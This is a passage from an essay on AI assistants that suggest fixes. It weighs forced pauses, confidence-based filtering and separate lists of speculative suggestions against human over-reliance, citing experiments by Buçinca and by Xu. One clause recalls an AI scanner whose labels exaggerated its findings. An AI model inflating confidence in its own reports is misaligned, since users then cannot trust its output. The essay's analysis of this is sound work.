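A 10-second pause after each of 100 suggestions would add about 17 minutes, which is little compared with the five hours that Clara or David would spend checking them. But people may still dislike the pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of making people think: having them answer first, having them wait for the AI's answer, and showing the AI's answer only on request. Together, these reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose its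 design by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the features that helped its customers most.

### What filtering might lose

The main objection to withholding low-confidence suggestions is that an assistant may assign its lowest confidence to its most original ideas. The filter would then remove the rare insights that make the assistant worth having.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, seeing a model's two best guesses improved people's accuracy even on the questions where the model was least confident. A filter that hid the guesses on those questions would have prevented that improvement.

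Xu and colleagues also tried choosing between the model's answer and people's unaided answers on the larger set of questions, according to how confident each was. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, barely better than the 68.9% for the model alone. The model's confidence was too similar for its right and wrong answers to show when people would do better. A filter based on such a weak signal would remove many good suggestions along with the bad ones.

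A better filter would also account for how valuable a suggestion would be if it were right. Suppose one suggestion has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 minutes and another has a 40% chance of saving 10. Clara gains an average of 11 minutes by checking the first, and David gains 5. Clara loses an average of 1 minute by checking the second, and David loses more. A filter based only on confidence would hide the first suggestion, even though it is the one worth checking. But the assistant would have to estimate the value of each suggestion, and the curl scanner's labels show how easily an AI can exaggerate.

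Another answer to the objection is to keep speculative ideas in a separate list that the user can open. David would normally see only the suggestions labelled "40%", as in the previous section, and could open the list of those labelled "2.5%" when he was stuck. Checking a speculative idea would usually lose him about 9 minutes. But if he had already spent two days on a fault, a right answer might save him another two, so an idea with a 2.5% chance of being right could be well worth checking.

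None of the experiments described so far compared a separate list with showing everything or with hiding the doubtful ideas completely. The closest evidence is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that people rely on an AI less blindly when they have to ask for its advice. But in the film experiments, people who could choose whether to consult the AI did so on most questions, even with money at stake. If David opened the list that readily, keeping it separate would protect him very little. He would have to check about 40 suggestions, at three minutes each, for every right one he found.
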